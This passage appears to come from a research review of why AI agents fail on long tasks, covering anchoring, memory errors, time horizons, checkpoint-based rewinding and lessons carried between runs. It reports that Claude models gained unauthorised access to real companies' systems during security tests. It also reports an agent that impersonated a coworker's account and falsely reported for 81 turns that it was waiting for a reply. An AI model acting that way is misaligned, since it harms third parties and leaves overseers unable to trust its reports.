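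Other evidence suggests that a long record does harm by itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a study of web agents that succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of a task but less than 10% when the same task came inside a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context, but the agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops.

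In HORIZON, planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer. In one memory failure, which the researchers call catastrophic forgetting, the agent ignores an early instruction that is still in its context. For example, it puts a refurbished product in the basket after the user asked for new ones only. This is almost the opposite of anchoring, in which early text has too much influence.

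The HORIZON category closest to these patterns is history error accumulation, in which earlier mistakes carry forward. One example is an agent that keeps clicking a button that doesn't work, which may be a form of over-persistence. Another is an agent that forgets to exclude deleted records from a table and then uses the table in every later analysis. Those later results would be wrong even if the agent had no bias towards its earlier work.

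### How much of the damage comes from anchoring or sunk costs

Neither study has a category for anchoring or the sunk-cost effect, but the dependable-agents data suggest that anchoring was the original fault in at most about half of the runs, and probably far fewer. In 42% of the runs, the original fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in another 11% an agent misread or dropped an observation. Anchoring could have started some of these errors, but it is a poor explanation for most of the rest, which include invented facts (26%), garbled handovers between agents and faulty tools.

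It could also prolong an error that had another cause. The most likely examples are the 19 runs, a fifth of the total, in which agents acknowledged contrary evidence and continued anyway. Even in those runs, an agent may have been deferring to another agent or may have misjudged how serious the problem was. In the 41 runs where agents never mentioned the evidence, they may have missed it.

Neither study varied past spending, so their data can't be used to estimate the effect of sunk costs. The closest measurement of harm from a bad record is the ALFWorld experiment, where the content of up to three failed actions lowered success by roughly two to four points, but copying could also explain that loss. Most of the large losses in long tasks therefore can't be attributed to either bias. Bad plans, invented facts, forgotten instructions and the dependence of later work on earlier work are better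 documented causes.

### Longer tasks and two reports from practice

These problems matter more as agents take on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

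If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 2.5% chance of failing for each hour of human work, and would complete 90% of tasks that take about four hours. The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ from each other, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

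Models that improve at checkable tasks also may not get better at noticing that a plan is bad, which often requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes behaviour that looks like anchoring. Hong tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

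This could be the attachment to one's own answer that Kumaran and colleagues measured. But a model may also keep a first attempt because it can't tell that the attempt is poor, because it has learned to finish quickly, or because it prefers the style of its own work. To test for attachment, Epoch could give models the same first draft, tell them in some runs that they wrote it and in others that a colleague did, and compare how much they change it.

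The other report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

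The opening statement worked somewhat like an anchor, since it came early and the models gave later evidence too little weight. But it was also an explicit claim from the operator, which is normally true in tests of this kind, so some scepticism about the contrary evidence was reasonable. Continuing is harder to defend, because even a small chance of breaking into a real company's systems is a good reason to stop and ask.

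Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains the incidents differently, attributing them to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning means favouring a conclusion because it is convenient, and "this is only a simulation" was convenient for a model trying to finish its task. Four incidents can't separate these causes. An experiment could try to separate them by varying the opening statement while keeping the later evidence and the task the same. The incidents are also rare. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

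### Returning to a saved state

When an agent discovers an error, it normally adds corrections to the existing run, which leaves the damaged files and failed reasoning in place. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead lets an agent go back to an earlier point in the run.

The system saves a checkpoint of the context and the agent's working files before each of the model's decisions. When the agent judges that it can't make progress, it reads a list of checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each one. It picks one and writes a note about what the failed attempt showed, such as which theories were false. The system then restores the files and the context to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

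The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever an agent submitted its work, a program described the first requirement that the work did not meet. A run ended in failure if the same requirement came up in five submissions in a row. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
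| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Rewind the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Rewind the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Rewind both but keep no note | 51.2% |

Two of the partial versions did worse than not rewinding. Rewinding only the context removes the agent's record of why its files look the way they do. An agent that keeps no note of its mistake can repeat it.

The version that restored only the files left the failed attempt in the context, and its task completion rate was 22 points lower than the full system's. The agent may have anchored on its earlier conclusions or copied its earlier actions. But the old text also described edits that the system had just undone, so the agent may have been confused about the state of its files. A version that kept the old text but clearly marked which edits had been undone could separate these explanations.

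Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and resumed each from the same point with two versions of the agent, one that could only continue and one that could rewind. They pointed out the repeated failure to both versions and prompted them to try a different approach. The agent recovered in 8% of cases when it could only continue and in 30% when it could rewind. Asking for a new approach is evidently not enough when the old files and context remain, though most of these runs stayed stuck even with rewinding.

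The large gain on the 82 tasks may overstate the benefit elsewhere. The researchers built this benchmark themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that are hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, agents completed 83.1% of tasks when rewinding and 78.7% when continuing. In both tests, agents also received automated feedback when their work was wrong. Without that feedback, an agent would have to notice the error itself, which agents in the dependable-agents study often failed to do.

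The agent also decides when to rewind. If it is reluctant to discard work, it may rewind too late, much as an agent without a tool for requesting help may keep trying when it should stop. A checkpoint saves the earlier work, so the agent has less to discard when it rewinds.

Restoring an agent's files can't undo its effects elsewhere. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring a checkpoint could have removed the agent's belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would have kept its new name.

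### Lessons that carry chance into the next task

Some agents write down lessons after a run and read them before the next one. This saves them from relearning everything, but it also lets a bad conclusion persist beyond the context in which it arose.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recorded runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%, with at least 180 runs for each. In the key condition, an agent had used the better tool and it had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the full success record, the latest failure and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

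One more failure should hardly affect the choice of tool if the tool has succeeded in 216 of 240 runs, because it lowers the success rate only from 90% to 89.6%. Yet across eleven models, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when it had the lesson, compared with 0.4% when it had an irrelevant note. Both sessions had the same record and the same failure, so the lesson caused the difference. If the better tool succeeds 90% of the time and the worse one 60%, the lesson would lower the success rate of the next run by about 3.4 percentage points.

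After reading its own lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson by Opus 5.5 reads, in part, "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Three example lessons that did mislead models recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and the models applied this advice to their first choice in the new session.

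Some of these choices were defensible. The effect was about 18 points in the half of the tasks where a recent failure could have meant that the tool was broken, but only about 4 points in the half where the record included a statement that failures were independent. The new session also had no indication that the lesson came from a single run it could already see, so it may have treated the lesson as evidence of wider experience.

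The same lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded. A lesson from one unlucky run may therefore stay in memory without doing harm until the next failure. Lucky successes with the worse tool also did little harm. The new session chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% without it.

Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped. Nakayashiki told the models to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time, which cut the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed a lesson to recommend no change cut it to 3.1%. Neither instruction helped Mistral Large 4 much, and its rate stayed between 15% and 19%.

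### What to keep when starting again

A completely fresh start removes misleading text but also throws away good work. In an example from Zhuang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then build a catalogue. The catalogue had to include six deliberately damaged files, which the agent was not allowed to change.

One agent, which could only continue from where it was, repaired the library but then ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting. This overwrote the six files, and the agent could not recreate them exactly. An agent that restarted after each failure recovered the original files every time but lost its repairs, and it failed in all 26 new attempts. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, returned to the point just before the catalogue step and noted which setting to avoid. It kept its repairs, recovered the files and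 met every requirement.

Agents that restarted also did worse than agents that continued on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They completed 70.8% of tasks, 7.9 percentage points fewer, even though they kept notes from their earlier attempts.

The 1% error rate shows why a partial return can be better. Suppose an agent is at step 60 of 100 and a test shows that its work was still correct at step 40. Without further checks, the choices are:

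| Choice | Steps still to complete | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 100 | 37% |
| Return to step 40 | 60 | 55% |
| Continue, if steps 41 to 60 are correct | 40 | 67% |
| Continue, if they contain an error | 40 | 0% |

Continuing is better than returning to step 40 only if the chance of an error in the last 20 steps is below 18%, the same as the chance of an error in any 20 steps. If repeating steps took no time or compute, any real sign of trouble would therefore be a reason to go back. Because repeating them does take time and compute, the sign has to be stronger.

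The table again assumes that errors are independent. If a false belief caused an error, returning to an earlier step helps only if the agent also drops the belief. The agent with the slow data job could return to its first step and still read the engineer's guess of 80% in the request, so it needs to keep its own measurement when it goes back.

An agent should therefore carry over the evidence along with the conclusion. If its note reads "The database took 4 of the 50 minutes when I timed the whole job" rather than "Don't bother with the database", it can check the claim in a later session or notice that conditions have changed. In the dependable-agents study, the annotating model judged that recording the source of each stored fact would have caught the error in 36 of the 95 runs. The agent can keep the half-finished queries in a separate file in case the database becomes the bottleneck.

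Notes like these can still mislead, because the agent that writes them chooses what counts as evidence. An instruction to look for opposing evidence, which helped some search agents, might make the notes more balanced. Researchers could test the effect of notes directly by stopping agents partway through a task and having them continue with the full record, only their measurements, only their conclusions, or nothing. If measurements alone worked best after a wrong start and the full record after a good one, an agent would still need a way to tell which start it had made.
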